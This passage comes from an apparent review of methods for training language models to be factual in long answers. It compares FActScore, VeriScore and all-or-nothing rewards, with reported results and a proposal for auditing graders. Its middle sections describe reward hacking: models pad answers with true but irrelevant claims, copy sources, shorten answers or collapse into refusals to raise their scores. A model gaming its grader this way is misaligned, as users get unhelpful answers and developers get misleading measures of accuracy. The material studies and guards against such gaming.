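| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical questions | Automated checker | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

On biographies, the checker scored answers about eight points higher than the annotators did, both before and after training, so the gains match. On medical questions, it scored them 13 points lower before training and three points lower afterwards, so its estimate of the gain is almost ten points higher. Training may have removed true claims that the checker had been wrongly rejecting, as well as false ones. Or the annotators may have missed errors, which would have raised the untrained model's score more because it made more of them. Either way, the answers became more accurate, but the size of the gain on medical questions can't be determined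 from the checker's score alone.

*FLAME* (2024) uses the same method, ranking ten biographies per person by FActScore to make its pairs, and adds separate pairs for following instructions. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it in 2026 with open reward models, because the originals were never released. They reproduced the gain in factuality, scoring 54.2 on biographies against the published 47.9. They did not reproduce the finding that this gain came without a loss of helpfulness. A language-model judge preferred their version's answers to those of an otherwise similar model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%.

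Chen, Kulikov and colleagues replaced fixed pairs with reinforcement learning, checking claims against Google results during training. Across six sets of questions, the factual precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o picked the new answers over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. DPO on the same kind of scores reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o picked its answers in only 37.8% of comparisons.

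When Amatya and colleagues reran this method, biography precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. They used a tenth of the published training, so their run does not show that the method fails at full length. On four sets of questions, none of the five training methods they compared did significantly better than the untrained model, except in two results on long answers. Results depended heavily on the design of the reward and little on whether training used fixed pairs or reinforcement learning.

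### How a model games a factuality score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had anticipated some of the problems. Their reward for an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}].$$

The first term is close to factual precision, the second rises with the number of supported claims, and the third is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. They tried the terms separately and together:

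| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

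The version that GPT-4o ranked lowest had the best precision and the second-most supported claims. It had inflated both figures by adding true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

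The first term alone is enough to encourage this. Adding a claim that the checker accepts with probability $q$ changes the term's expected value from $F/(T+1)$ to $(F+q)/(T+2)$, which is higher whenever $q$ exceeds the current value. Another invented answer, with 20 of its 25 claims supported, scores 0.769. Adding a trivial statement that is certain to pass raises the score to 0.778, while adding an obscure true detail that the checker accepts half the time lowers the expected score to 0.759. The rule that penalizes the details in answer A therefore also rewards padding.

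Amatya and colleagues also found padding in their rerun, where 36% of the trained model's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of every method that wrote long answers by 4 to 15 points. Irrelevant claims can therefore raise the scores of models trained on factuality.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a test for trivial statements, which checks each sentence against the question alone and removes it if the question already supports it. This would remove sentences that repeat what the user said, but not the passage about immigration law, since the question about Wildes doesn't imply any of it. A relevance judge is better suited to that passage. The paper also describes how models that write from retrieved documents can game the score by copying their sources, because copied sentences are always supported.

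Rewards for coverage alone have the opposite weakness. Some developers score answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, but a model can game this reward too. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision term that requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct. Its results favour the combination over other rubric-based methods. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage with a checklist of facts and truthfulness with a separately trained model. Both are prepared in advance, so training needs no search. The checklist comes from what the base model already knows and has stated correctly. An obscure fact could therefore earn credit without a search engine having to find it again, but only if it is on the list.

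Models also raise their factuality scores by writing less or refusing to answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues required the two answers in each DPO pair to be within 10% of each other in length, since accurate answers tend to be shorter and a model trained on unmatched pairs learns to write less. They also required the two precision scores to differ by more than ten points, which would exclude the pair A and B. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt one method, trained on short questions, that shrank its long answers to a single word. Another collapsed into refusals whenever they used the published learning rate or skipped its first stage. The version of that model released by its developers scored 5.71 on short factual questions, against 2.00 for its base model, but it declined most of the questions and the score excluded refusals.

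### One verdict for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) score each answer as a whole instead of claim by claim. A language model compares the answer with passages from web pages that the researchers collected in advance. The reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise.

This changes the direction of the checker's errors, because a true claim that the passages do not mention is not penalized. In the invented example, A would earn 1 and B would earn 0 if the passages contradicted B's false claim. Otherwise, the two would tie. But fabricated claims that nobody has written about also pass, since search results rarely contradict a claim.

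The method nevertheless worked well on a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. The table compares it with other ways of training the same model. The first figure is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a second set of long answers. The second is the AlpacaEval score, for which a language model judges the quality of answers to general requests.

| Training | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval |
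|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the all-or-nothing verdict | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the fall in quality under VeriScore to gaming of the reward, with answers drifting towards irrelevant facts or trivially true high-level statements. As they describe it, their VeriScore reward had no relevance term, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary. The table therefore compares the new reward with a weak version of the old one.

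After training, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. This is the best evidence here that training can remove errors without removing information. It would be stronger if the researchers had reported which correct claims remained, because a model could replace an obscure fact with a familiar one without changing the count.

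An all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers more than a reward based on the share of claims that pass. If each true claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged as contradicted, an answer with 30 true claims would pass 55% of the time and one with 14 would pass 75%. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps answers from getting ever shorter. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set that penalty too low, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that had few errors but won fewer comparisons.

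Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict also led the model to respond with true but less relevant statements. Not penalizing claims that lack evidence therefore does not prevent padding unless the score covers the answer as a whole.

### Testing the grader before and after training

A checker that passes a test on ordinary answers may still fail on the answers that training produces, because training rewards answers that the checker wrongly approves. Human checks are therefore most useful on the trained model's own output. Tian and colleagues did this, but few others have. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say they did no human validation because of its cost, which they put at $4 an answer. At that price, checking their 183 biographies before and after training would have cost about $1,500, probably a small sum beside training on 40 high-end processors with another 32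 for the checker. Instead, they scored the final model with the original VeriScore, which uses different language models from their faster version. This guards against quirks of one model, but both versions judge claims by the same kind of evidence.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, tested a related risk, that VeriScore might agree less with people on text it had helped to shape. Their system consults a fact-checker based on VeriScore as it writes, and rewrites sentences that fail. Six annotators judged single sentences, with the full answer for context, and could search online. Kappa between people and VeriScore was 0.61 for an ordinary system that retrieves documents and 0.65 for theirs. This is somewhat reassuring, but only 95 of the 120 judgements were usable. If those were divided evenly between the two systems, each kappa could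 be off by about 0.2.

Kappa and overall agreement rates, such as the 75% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader, don't show whether a checker more often accepts false claims or rejects true ones. For training, a developer also needs to know how many true claims the grader rejected and whether most of them were obscure.

A developer could supply this by mixing hidden test claims into the checker's work at intervals during training. One set would be obscure claims that specialists had confirmed, and the other would be false claims in both cautious and confident wording. In the invented example, the preference flips when the checker accepts fewer than 75% of the obscure true claims. Estimating a rate near 75% to within five points would take about 290 of those claims.
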